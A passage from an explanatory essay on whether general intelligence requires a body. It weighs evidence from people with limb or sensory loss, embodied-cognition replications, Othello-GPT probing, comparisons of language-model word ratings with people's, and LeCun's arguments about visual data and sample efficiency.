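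Other findings also suggest that people can rely largely on vision for tasks thought to draw on experience of movement. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* reports that some people whose faces have been paralysed since birth recognise facial expressions efficiently, though they may have developed unusually good vision for it. *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task* reports a more surprising result from one man born without arms, who had never even had phantom sensations of them. When judging whether a picture showed a left or a right hand, he took longer if the hand was in a position that would be awkward to reach, just as other people do, and he was as fast and accurate as they were. Psychologists had taken this delay as a sign that people mentally move their own hands, but his result means it can't be reliable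 evidence that someone is drawing on experience of moving them.

Nearly all of these people could walk, and some had partial arms or hands. Spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that kills the nerve cells that control the muscles, is a more severe test because many children with it never crawl or walk. Alexander von Gontard and colleagues (2002) tested 96 children and teenagers with the disease and found that their average intelligence was in the normal range, though some had milder forms and could walk. The same year, James Rivière and Roger Lécuyer reported that toddlers with the disease did as well as healthy children of the same age on a task where they searched for a hidden object. Cerebral palsy can limit movement just as much, but evidence from it is harder to interpret because the brain injury that causes it may also affect thinking directly.

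This can be reconciled with the findings about crawling, because a child can control what happens next without crawling. A toddler who cannot walk can look from one thing to another, reach for things nearby, and tell an adult to carry her to the window. The evidence fits the idea that learning about space usually depends on some control over what one sees, and that crawling is the most common way to get that control.

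### The laboratory case for embodied understanding

Psychologists have also looked for signs that healthy adults use their bodies to understand language. According to the theory, someone who reads about a volleyball serve partly re-creates the experience of seeing and performing one, a process called simulation. One of the best-known pieces of evidence for simulation is the *action-sentence compatibility effect*. In the original experiment, Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked 35 people whether sentences made sense. Some sentences described movement towards the reader, such as "Art handed you the pen", and others described movement away. People answered yes by moving a hand either towards or away from their bodies. They were 155 milliseconds (about 9 per cent) faster when the direction of the hand matched the sentence.

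Glenberg and Kaschak later joined a much larger attempt to repeat the finding. Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, ran one version of the experiment in 18 laboratories and analysed the results of 1,278 people. Before collecting data, they published their methods and said they would treat an effect under 50 milliseconds as negligible.

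The participants held down a button while listening to a sentence, then released it and moved to another key if the sentence made sense. None of the 18 laboratories found a reliable effect. Among native English speakers, the average time before releasing the button was 1,935 milliseconds whether or not the directions matched.

Morey and colleagues concluded that their result weakens the published case for embodied cognition but does not refute it. The case also includes evidence from other experiments and from brain scans, which show activity in areas that control movement while people process language. The scans don't show whether this activity helps people understand, because it might be a by-product of having understood already.

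In *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* (Körner, Castillo and colleagues, 2023), Glenberg and eleven other researchers reply more fully that the effect is real but small and depends on timing. An earlier analysis that combined many experiments had found that people were faster in the matching direction if they moved soon after the sentence, but slower if there was a longer delay. Körner and colleagues also point out that in almost all of the 12 laboratories that tested native English speakers, the results clustered around two values, one positive and one negative. Perhaps some people prepared their movement early and others late, so the two effects cancelled out.

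They call this explanation speculation, and it doesn't deserve much weight yet because they thought of it after seeing the results. But it is easy to test. Experimenters could set the delay themselves, predict in advance which delays should speed people up and which should slow them down, and run the experiment again in many laboratories. If the effect reversed as predicted, the failed replication would look much less damaging.

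Even a reliable effect might mean less than its discoverers hoped. *Sentence-based mental simulations* suggests that people may be reacting to the last words of the sentences, many of which end with phrases such as "to you" or "to Andy", and not to the meaning of the whole sentence. Körner and colleagues also describe an experiment suggesting that the effect depends less on direct experience. Some people learned from a definition that an invented word, "mende", meant a head with electrodes in it, and others learned that it meant an artificial foot. When they later judged the sentence "You scratch your mende", the first group was quicker to respond with an upward movement and the second with a downward one. None of them had ever seen or touched a mende, but they all had heads and feet, so the definition had grounded words to build on, as Harnad's account requires.

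The most practical evidence comes from teaching children to read. Glenberg and his colleagues gave children toys to move as they read a story. A child who read about a farmer taking a cart to the barn, for example, would move the toy farmer and the cart. The children understood these stories better, but the improvement carried over to stories without toys only after they had also practised imagining the movements. Acting things out seems to be a good way to learn, at least for a child who already has a body and knows how to use it.

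Embodied-cognition researchers disagree about how much simulation matters. Some think people cannot understand concepts without it, some think it helps, and some think it does nothing. Only the first view would support the claim that intelligence needs a body. A small difference in reaction times cannot establish that view, because someone can respond to a sentence a few milliseconds later and still understand it perfectly well. Supporters of the first view also have to explain how people born without arms recognise ordinary arm actions as well as anyone else.

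### Stephen Hawking and Helen Keller

People who argue about AGI usually mention two famous individuals instead of these studies. Chen and colleagues, who think AGI has already arrived, answer the objection that language models have no body by citing the physicist Stephen Hawking. As Johnson summarises their argument, Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and his intelligence did not suffer, so intelligence should not require the ability to move.

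This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that an intelligent system must be able to move while it thinks, but few critics think so. Dreyfus's claim was about how people learn what matters, and Hawking learned that over two decades of walking and handling things. He coxed a rowing boat as a student at Oxford, and was 21 when doctors diagnosed the motor neurone disease that gradually paralysed him. Afterwards he could still see, hear and feel. Children who have had spinal muscular atrophy from infancy are a much better example for Chen and colleagues, because they had less chance to learn by moving.

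Thorbecke notes that people often cite Helen Keller as evidence that language is the best path to machines as intelligent as humans, but uses her life to argue that machines will also need touch. What happened at the water pump better supports the argument about touch, since Keller felt the water as her teacher spelled "water". But her life cannot show that touch was enough either, because she could see and hear until an illness at 19 months, by which time she was walking and had started to talk. She wrote in her autobiography that she had already learned that word before the illness, and that she went on making a sound for it after she had lost the rest of her speech.

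Someone born deaf and blind would be a better case. Such a person would still have touch, smell, taste and movement, so even a very successful education would show only that someone can do without sight and hearing.

### Losing one sense and losing all of them

The same limit applies to every case here. People born blind can touch and hear, and people born without arms can see. Children with severe muscle weakness can usually see, hear, feel and make some movements of their own. Even if intelligence can develop without any particular one of these abilities, it doesn't follow that it could develop with none of them.

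All of these people also have human brains, which evolved in creatures with bodies. Some of what they would otherwise learn through their bodies may therefore be present from birth. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that people born blind have brain areas specialised for thinking about living things, much as sighted people do, although the two groups judge differently how similar one bird is to another. Hearing and touch may have shaped these areas, or evolution may have. Thorbecke mentions a fossil study which found that primates evolved more dexterous hands as their brains developed. A language model doesn't directly inherit anything like this. It has to get what it needs from its design and its training data, though much of that data was produced by people who did inherit it.

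The evidence makes the embodiment objection much less plausible if it claims that general intelligence requires sight, hands or the ability to walk. It also challenges Dreyfus's view that intelligence requires a body very like ours, since people with very different bodies find much the same things relevant. But they share our needs, pains and pleasures, so a defender of Dreyfus could say that these are the bodily features that matter.

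No human case could settle whether intelligence is possible with no body at all. Suppose someone was born without any working senses and never learned to think. This might be because thinking requires a body, or because a human brain needs signals from a body to develop properly. The second requirement need not apply to a computer.

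## Experiments on what language models know about the physical world

Language models have no bodies, but they have processed a great deal of writing about colours, tools and staircases. Researchers can test how much these models have learned about the physical world from that text. Some examine a model's internal workings, and others compare its answers with people's.

### Looking inside a model

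When a network processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. To test whether these numbers contain the locations of cities, researchers record the activations for many cities and train a *probe*, a much simpler program, to predict each location from the activations alone. If the probe also works for cities it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about where cities are.

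The model might not use the information that a probe finds in its activations. Researchers therefore also alter the activations until the probe gives a different answer, and check whether the model's output changes to match.

In early work on colour, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that the activations for colour words in BERT, a language model trained only on text, had a geometry related to a standard three-dimensional map of colours. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) used prompts instead. They gave models a few examples connecting words to a small world, such as which way "left" is in a grid, and found that some models could then use related words such as "right". This bears on the mirror-image problem, in which text alone cannot settle which side "left" refers to. A model that has already learned how direction words relate to one another may need only a few examples to connect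 all of them to the world.

In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained probes on the Llama 2 models and used them to estimate the latitude and longitude of places and the dates of historical figures and events. A model could learn these locations from writing that mentions neighbouring towns together.

### Othello-GPT, step by step

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of the squares played does not directly show which player holds each square.

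Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network called Othello-GPT on lists of this kind.

1. *Training.* The network learned to predict the next move from 20 million games of random legal moves. Its whole vocabulary was the names of 60 squares, since the other four have discs on them from the start. Nobody told it the rules, or that the squares formed a board.
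2. *Ruling out memorisation.* After training, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. Li and colleagues then trained a copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of the possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent on games it had never met.
3. *Probing.* Li and colleagues trained probes to say whether each square was empty, black or white. The simplest kind, a linear probe, was wrong at least 20 per cent of the time. A more flexible probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time at the best layer. On an untrained network, the flexible probe was wrong about 26 per cent of the time, so its success depended on what Othello-GPT had learned.
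4. *Intervention.* They altered the activations until the probe reported a different state for one square, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, it wrongly included or left out an average of 0.12 moves. Without the alteration, the figure was 2.68. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this to hearing a bird outside your window call out legal moves in your game, then finding that it has arranged two kinds of seeds in a grid that matches the board. If you swapped one seed for the other kind and the bird's next call changed to match, you would conclude that it was using the grid.

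One doubt about the original experiment was that a flexible probe might compute some of the board state itself rather than read it from the network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely removed this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They found that a linear probe is enough if it classifies discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. Its accuracy reached 99.6 per cent, compared with 75 per cent when it classified discs as black or white. This makes sense because the rules are the same for both players, so the network doesn't have to track colours separately. They could also change a disc's owner in the network's representation of the board by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations.

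### A board or a bundle of shortcuts

Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often finishes computing the legal moves at an earlier layer than the board. This does not fit the simple account, in which it works out the board first and then derives the moves from it. When few squares are empty, it may be able to find legal moves from simpler cues. But editing its internal representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, so it seems to use the board alongside other methods.

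*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, argues that the network works out the board from many independent rules of thumb, each covering a small area. One rule is roughly that if someone has played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are more likely to be the opponent's. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct it. The researchers also found 610 neurons that responded almost perfectly to patterns of discs that make particular moves legal. They could not rule out that the network also learned a single short procedure, but they thought it probably had not.

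This finding weakens the case for a world model less than it seems to. The network has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so it cannot replay the game one move at a time. A reader commented on the report that an ordinary program for checking moves would also look like a heap of unrelated checks if it ran them all at once. Local rules can together produce a representation of the board, and the interventions show that the network uses it. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), which supports the idea that the network learned a world model, defines one as a representation or mapping of a world, ideally one that preserves its structure. That definition doesn't depend on how the network computes the board.

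A harder test is whether the network relies on the board when it learns something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gave each board position a random label of 0 or 1 and trained networks on a few examples. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, and a network that relies on the position should give those sequences the same label. A network that always did so would score 1. A transformer, the usual design for language models, scored 0.70 after learning to play legal Othello moves and 0.71 with no Othello training. On a second score, for telling different positions apart, the transformer trained on Othello did worse, scoring 0.62 against 0.84 for the one without Othello training. Four other designs improved on the first score after learning Othello but did worse on the second.

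In their mistakes, the networks tended to treat two positions as alike if they allowed the same next moves, even when the discs were different. Predicting legal moves had never required them to tell such positions apart.

### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Vafa and colleagues did a similar experiment with planets. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun, and it learned to predict their positions almost perfectly, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then gave it some examples of the gravitational force on a planet and had it predict the rest, which it did poorly. When they searched for a formula that would fit its predictions, they got a nonsensical one, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. Some did not include distance.

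Critics of language models have long suspected that a system can predict records of the world without grasping how the world works, and this looks like a clear case. But the test was also hard for a reason that had little to do with understanding, because the network received only positions, which gave it little evidence of the planets' masses. When a planet is much lighter than its sun, its mass affects the force on it but hardly changes its path. The program that Vafa and colleagues used for comparison, which recovered the correct law, received the masses directly. The lack of mass data may explain some of the network's errors, but not the formulas that left out distance.

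It is also unclear whether the network failed because it lacked a body. Vafa and colleagues mention a 2023 experiment in which Pablo Lemos and colleagues built Newton's laws of motion into another network without a body, trained it on orbits, and recovered his law of gravity from it. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the transformer failed. It describes the reason as still unclear, though its title suggests that the assumptions built into a network may be responsible. The transformer's failure gives AGI forecasters a reason to doubt that accurate prediction always brings a reusable world model, but it is much weaker evidence that acting in the world is the only remedy.

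### Comparing models' judgements with people's

These small networks learned only from moves or orbits. Large language models learn from writing about almost everything, so researchers can ask them the same questions they ask people. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared people's and models' ratings of about 4,442 words.

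The human ratings came from two existing collections, one from 829 people and the other from 3,500. They cover 18 features of each word's meaning. Seven are not directly sensory, such as how pleasant or exciting the thing is and how easy it is to imagine. Six concern the senses, including touch, smell and sensations inside the body. Five concern movement, such as how much people experience a flower through actions of the hand and arm. Xu and colleagues had each of four models from 2023 rate the words four times. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were also trained on images.

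People disagree too, so Xu and colleagues checked whether each model agreed with individual people about as well as those people agreed with each other. GPT-4 met this standard on all seven non-sensory features, four of the six sensory features and two of the five movement features. The other models met it on two to four non-sensory features and on no sensory or movement features.

An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), gives more of the correlations between the two OpenAI models' average ratings and people's:

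| Feature | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pleasantness | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Ease of imagining | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Foot and leg movement | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Median of the non-sensory features | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Median of the sensory and movement features | 0.35 | 0.57 |

Comparing features one at a time can miss how they combine. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but people consider pasta more similar to noodles than to roses. Xu and colleagues therefore also compared how similar each pair of words was across a whole group of features. The OpenAI models did only slightly worse on sensory features than on non-sensory ones, but much worse on movement. The Google models did about equally poorly on sensory features and movement.

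Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the models' weakness on movement: people may seldom describe movement in writing, or this knowledge may depend on experience with a body. Asking people who have never walked to rate the words for foot and leg movement could help separate these explanations. If their ratings matched other people's, a lack of bodily experience would be a poor explanation for the models' errors. If their ratings differed from other people's in the same way the models' did, the case for bodily experience would be stronger.

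### What the ratings measure

At first, the models kept generating replies that they had no body and so could not experience anything. Xu and colleagues changed the question to how much "human beings" experience each thing, so the task became predicting what people report. A model could wrongly predict how strongly people connect flowers with their torsos and still give good advice on arranging flowers.

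The results also depended on the question. GPT-4's ratings for hand and arm movement correlated with people's at 0.66, but the correlation was 0.88 when Xu and colleagues used a separate set of human ratings about grasping. Models may also have relevant information that a simple request doesn't bring out. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study in which training models further on some of the human ratings substantially improved their performance. The models improved without being given a body, and they may have learned either something new about bodies or how people use the rating scale.

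Larger models also tend to do better. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that their ratings of how strongly words involve each sense were closer to people's than smaller models' ratings were, though differences remained. GPT-4o, for example, gave higher ratings than people did for hearing, touch and sensations inside the body.

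Another test is to have a model come up with a concept's properties on its own. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list properties of abstract concepts, such as associated feelings and social situations. Across 21 models, the answers differed greatly and consistently from people's. The paper also reports finding features inside Google's Gemma models that relate to the senses, internal states and social life. A model may therefore have some of the information without producing it when asked an open question. This would still limit the model in tasks where nobody supplies the right prompt.

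Ningyu Xu, Xipeng Qiu and colleagues (2025) draw a more favourable conclusion from similar comparisons. They argue that human-like concepts can emerge from predicting language alone, because the resulting representations match people's judgements and patterns of brain activity. This claim and the result of the word-rating study can both be true if text teaches how concepts relate to each other but leaves out some of what the senses add.

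### Whether images made the difference

GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images, so Xu, Peng and colleagues asked whether this explained their better results. The more closely a feature was connected with sight in the human ratings, the more GPT-4 tended to improve on GPT-3.5. The strength of this connection accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement between features, and 26 per cent for Gemini compared with PaLM. The benefits also appeared to extend to touch. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, agree that the study supports a role for vision, but note that it leaves open whether hearing, smell and taste would add anything.

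GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much more than its use of images, which makes it hard to attribute its progress to images. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) credited better training on text instead. They had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge how similar pairs of colours, sounds and tastes were, after three worked examples. If images explained GPT-4's progress, it should have improved most on colour, but its lead over the average of the older models was 0.15 for colour, 0.16 for pitch and 0.16 for taste.

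Xu and colleagues' own study contains a hint of the same thing. They report that DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4. They take this as support for their main finding, since DeepSeek-V3 also struggled with the senses and movement. But the result also suggests that better training on text can produce some of the gains they attribute to images.

Marjieh and colleagues' other results show how much sensory structure a model can get from language. The best correlations between the models' judgements and people's were 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness and for colour, 0.57 for spoken consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for the sound quality of musical instruments. The data on pitch and consonants were new, so the models could not have memorised them, and on these two GPT-4 did about as well as the consistency of the human data would allow. Arranging the colours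 by GPT-4's similarity judgements reproduced the colour wheel. The models also treated notes an octave apart as especially similar, as Western listeners do.

However, the models never saw or heard anything during these tests. They received colours as numerical codes, and anyone who knows some music theory can work out that doubling a note's frequency raises it by an octave. The judgements could therefore come from calculation and textbook knowledge. This is still knowledge about the senses, much like what people born blind know about colour. It would be less useful to a system that had to notice a wrong note in a recording, because that system would need some way of hearing.

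### Words from one child's camera

Adding images to a model's training gives it a connection to the world but no control over what it sees. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows what a network can learn under these conditions. The study used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on its head at various times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered only about 1 per cent of the child's waking life.

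The network received 600,000 still frames and transcripts of 37,500 utterances. It learned to give similar lists of numbers to frames and utterances that occurred together, and different lists to those that did not. Vong and colleagues then gave it a word, such as "ball", and four pictures to choose from. On scenes from the child's own life, it chose correctly 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Another copy, trained with the frames and utterances randomly re-paired, scored 26.7 per cent.

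The network did worse on pictures of unfamiliar examples on white backgrounds, getting 34.7 per cent right. CLIP, a similar kind of network trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, got 99.4 per cent. So a passive learner can overcome this weakness with much more data. Needing that much data may be a practical problem, but it doesn't show that the learner needs to act.

The network confused "hand" with sand because people mostly talked about the child's hand while the child was playing with sand. This mistake is harder to fix by watching. A child can move a hand and see that the sand does not move with it. More varied recordings might also solve the problem, but acting lets a learner create the evidence it needs.

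The experiment separates grounding from acting. Like the kitten that rode in Held and Hein's carousel, the network took no actions of its own, but it still learned many words. Vong and colleagues point out, however, that it benefited indirectly from the child's actions and attention. The child turned to look at things and played with them, and other people talked about what was happening. The network learned from one person's life in roughly the way a language model learns from many people's writing. It also learned from still frames, which probably made verbs harder to learn, and one might expect a body to matter most for verbs.

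### Judging spaces and physical events

Tests that use video come closer than word ratings to measuring practical physical judgement, such as whether a sofa will go round a bend. *Thinking in Space* (2024), by Jihan Yang and colleagues, introduced a test with more than 5,000 questions about videos of indoor spaces, on topics such as distances, room sizes and routes between objects. People answered about 79 per cent correctly, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model at the time, scored about 45 per cent. In 2025 researchers at Meta released IntPhys 2, which tests whether a system can tell possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. People were almost always right, while most models did little better than guessing.

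These models are several generations old, so their scores are poor estimates of what a model could do in late 2026. They do show that a model can write fluently and still have poor spatial judgement. The embodiment objection predicts that models will keep scoring below humans if they get more text and video but no experience of acting. If such models reached the human score on new videos, that would be strong evidence against the prediction. If only models trained in simulated worlds or on robots caught up, that would support the practical claim but not the necessity claim.

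### What the experiments leave open about meaning

Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on form cannot learn what the form is about. Othello-GPT is some evidence against this, because it was trained only on the names of squares and learned to track the board, which was not in its training data. Bender and Koller could reply that the state of the board follows from the moves by fixed rules, while no such rules link the word "coconut" to a coconut. The experiment still shows that a network can learn about the hidden process behind a sequence, at least when that process is simple enough.

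Probes and interventions cannot show that Othello-GPT's states are about Othello. A hotel could have 64 rooms whose lights change according to exactly the same rules as the discs on an Othello board, and a porter could record the changes using the same 60 labels as the Othello moves. A network trained on the porter's records could end up with the same connection strengths as Othello-GPT, and probes and interventions would then work equally well on both. If the states of one network are about discs and those of the other are about lights, the difference must come from how the networks were trained or how people use them.

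Philosophers interpret the same data differently. Someone who thinks training can give a network's internal state a function has reason to say that Othello-GPT represents discs. Dennett could say that describing the network as tracking a board predicts what it will do, and that there is no further question about whether it really represents one. Searle could accept every measurement, including closer agreement between models' ratings and people's, and still say that the models only manipulate symbols.

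*Symbols and grounding in large language models* proposes a more practical standard, under which there is little reason to say that grounding matters for explaining behaviour if researchers cannot find a measurable difference between the concepts of a grounded model and an ungrounded one. This is the right standard for forecasting what AI systems will be able to do, though it would not satisfy Searle.

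## The practical argument from data, touch and learning speed

Some critics accept that a machine could in principle learn about the physical world from recordings, but doubt that anyone will build one soon. They usually begin with an old puzzle about which tasks are hard for computers.

### Moravec's paradox and evolutionary time

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make a computer play draughts as well as an adult, and difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Researchers now call this pattern *Moravec's paradox*. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) gives another example. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, which few people can do in their heads. They didn't match people at drawing a box around each cat in a photograph, which almost anyone can do, until the 2010s.

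Moravec thought evolution explained why perception and movement are harder to engineer than abstract reasoning. Natural selection has been improving animals' eyes and limbs for hundreds of millions of years, so they are hard for engineers to match. Abstract reasoning is so recent that selection has hardly begun to refine it.

Brooks (1990) used evolutionary dates to make a similar argument in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish about 550 million years ago, and humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago. Writing is less than 5,000 years old. Brooks concluded that language, expert knowledge and reasoning must all be "rather simple" once an animal can move around and sense its surroundings well enough to survive and reproduce. He recognized that the same dates could mean that symbols were the key invention, and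 that AI researchers could skip the earlier stages and start there. He rejected this reading because mobile robots that relied on symbols had performed worse than physically grounded ones.

The dates are weaker evidence than they look. Almost three of the 3.5 billion years passed before fish appeared, and for most of that time nothing on Earth had eyes or limbs. Reasoning may also have evolved late because few animals would have benefited from it, not because it depends on everything that evolved earlier. The robots' performance is evidence about how to build a robot, but it doesn't show whether a system that isn't a robot can reason.

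Erdil thinks that a skill's age is only half of the explanation, because selection will not improve a skill much unless it also matters a great deal for survival. He adds that the human genome is far too small to specify the strengths of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, so evolution must have worked mainly on how the brain learns. If he is right, people's advantage in seeing and moving comes from better learning methods, and an AI system with worse methods can sometimes compensate with more data.

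He therefore expects AI to automate software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and scientific research before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. This forecast hardly counts against AGI in the cognitive sense, because AI could master reasoning first if reasoning is the easier part. A critic who argues from Moravec's paradox that AGI is far off must also assume either that reasoning cannot get far without perception and movement, as Brooks believed in 1990, or that AGI includes physical skill by definition.

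### How much a four-year-old has seen

LeCun thinks reasoning cannot get far without them, and his best-known argument compares the data that a child and a language model receive. He gave these figures in a March 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*:

- *The child.* A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. If the optic nerves carry 20 megabytes a second, about 10¹⁵ bytes have reached the child's visual cortex.
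- *The model.* The largest models had trained on about 10¹³ tokens, which are words or parts of words. At two bytes each, that is 2 × 10¹³ bytes. Someone reading for eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through it.

On these figures, the child has received about 50 times as much data as the model. According to *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025), the figure of 20 megabytes a second comes from two optic nerves with a million fibres each, with each fibre carrying 10 bytes a second.

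By July 2026, LeCun put the child's and the model's totals at roughly 10¹⁴ bytes each, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. Despite the headline, these estimates no longer give the child a lead. The child's total implies about 2 megabytes a second, a tenth of the earlier rate. LeCun's argument now depends less on the amount of data than on its kind. He says video is repetitive but dense with information about how the world works.

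The lower rate has reasonable support. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite recordings from guinea pig retinas which, scaled up to a human eye, give about 10 million bits a second. For two eyes that is 2.5 megabytes. But the answer depends heavily on where along the visual pathway one measures. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, give figures for the cells that detect light, for the optic nerve and for human behaviour, while *The restless brain* covers what gets through to the cortex. Multiplying each rate by 57.6 million seconds, and counting both eyes, gives very different totals:

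| What the rate measures | Bits per second | Bytes by age four | Source of the rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity of the eye's cone cells | 1.6 billion per eye | About 10¹⁶ | Zheng and Meister |
| Capacity of the optic nerve, at most | 100 million per eye | About 10¹⁵ | Zheng and Meister |
| Output of the retina | 10 million per eye | About 10¹⁴ | Xie and Alanwar |
| Output of the retina, lower estimate | 1 million | About 10¹³ | *The restless brain* |
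| Signals reaching the input layer of the visual cortex | 10,000 | About 10¹¹ | *The restless brain* |
| Choices that affect the outcome of a task | 10 | About 10⁸ | Zheng and Meister |

The last figure comes from measuring what people do. A fast typist hits ten keys a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, which makes 10 bits a second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that such figures count only differences that change the result, so hitting a key harder adds nothing. The figure is a poor estimate of how much a child learns, because children can learn from a scene without acting on it.

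Zheng and Meister doubt that people absorb much more than this unconsciously. They cite an experiment on kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens saw lines whose orientations spanned about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and their visual systems partly adapted. Even perfect adaptation would have required only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. Zheng and Meister argue that other general features of natural scenes, such as the spread of colours, also take only a few bits to learn. But their calculation leaves out much of what a child learns by looking, such as that cups fall or which drawer has the spoons in it.

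Raw bytes are a bad measure of useful information. At the rate LeCun now uses, a baby looking at the ceiling for an hour receives about 7 gigabytes, while the complete works of Shakespeare take up about 5 megabytes. Lex Fridman similarly suggested in the 2024 interview that language is already compressed and contains far more wisdom per byte than visual data. LeCun replied that language only approximates what people perceive and think, and that most of our knowledge comes from dealing with the physical world.

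LeCun also considers repetition in video an advantage, according to Le's notes. In self-supervised learning, a system learns to predict a hidden part of its data from the rest, which works only if the parts are related. Repetition is therefore a good reason to train on video, but it doesn't make a byte of video worth as much as a byte of text.

According to one set of estimates from the 1980s, which Xie and Alanwar reproduce, vision supplies 10 million bits a second, touch 1 million and hearing 100,000. A child born blind would then receive roughly a tenth of the data that a sighted child does. Yet blind children learn to talk, and as adults they understand a great deal even about how things look. If learning depended on the number of bytes, they should have fallen far behind. Touch and hearing would still supply nearly 10¹³ bytes in four years, so LeCun's claim that people learn from rich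 sensory experience survives, but we can't infer from the byte count how much of that experience they need.

Even if the comparison were exact, it would support training on video rather than giving the system a body. The kitten that rode in Held and Hein's carousel received about as many bytes as the one that walked, so counting bytes can't show that a body is needed. LeCun himself says the reality a system needs for grounding could be simulated.

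The main obstacle LeCun describes is the difficulty of predicting video, rather than the shortage of bytes. A language model can give a probability to every possible next word because its vocabulary is finite, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. When a camera pans across a room, a system cannot know what the carpet will look like, so one that tries to predict every pixel produces a blur. LeCun's alternative, JEPA, turns the complete image and a partly hidden copy into two abstract summaries, then learns to predict the first summary from the second. This lets it ignore details it cannot predict, such as the look of the carpet. LeCun says his company's video models already detect impossible events on screen. If the method works as well as he hopes, a system could acquire some physical common sense by watching video, and the embodiment objection would lose one of its main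 practical supports.

### The teenage driver and the house cat

LeCun also compares machines with people and animals that learn quickly. In 2024 he said that any 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours, and any 10-year-old can learn in one go to clear the table and fill the dishwasher, while language models that pass the bar exam can do neither. In July 2026, according to The Next Web, he still held that no machine can do what a 10-year-old or even a house cat does, and that there are no domestic robots or cars that drive themselves under all conditions.

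Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* quotes LeCun's 2024 estimate that a cat has about 800 million neurons with 2,000 connections each, or 1.6 trillion in total. By one account, GPT-4 consisted of eight models with 220 billion connection strengths each, or 1.76 trillion. On these figures, AI had as many connections as a cat's brain but still could not do what a cat does, so LeCun inferred that it lacked something other than size.

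Counting connections is a crude way to compare a brain with a network, and the cat would do badly on the model's tasks too. The comparison still shows that a system can be good with language without being able to move around a house. It is much weaker evidence about how quickly cats learn, because a cat is born with a nervous system that evolution has already adapted to the things cats do.

The teenager also has a head start. LeCun explains the 20 hours by saying that people already have mental models of how the physical world behaves, so a learner driver doesn't have to discover that heavy things take time to stop. The 20 hours is therefore the time needed to add one skill to 17 years of experience. The fair comparison is with an AI system that has already trained on a great deal of video and now has to learn to drive. If it still needed thousands of hours, the problem would be its learning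 method, whereas needing only 20 would mean that the earlier gap came from a lack of background knowledge.

Both comparisons belong to a broader argument about *sample efficiency*, or how much a learner gets from each example. The difference is easiest to measure in language. Xie and Alanwar give estimates that a person has taken in between 30 million and 400 million words by age 20, three to five orders of magnitude fewer than a large language model trains on. *AI Learning Efficiency* calculates a deliberately generous upper limit of about 105 million words by age four, assuming a child hears 100 words a minute for 12 hours every day.

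Children may need so few words because they can see and touch what people are talking about, as a critic could argue, or because the brain has a better way of learning, as Erdil believes. Children born blind don't need trillions of words either, so sight, at least, doesn't explain the difference. If the brain's method is the reason, the remedy is a better algorithm, and researchers could look for one without building robots.

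### Learning by watching and learning by doing

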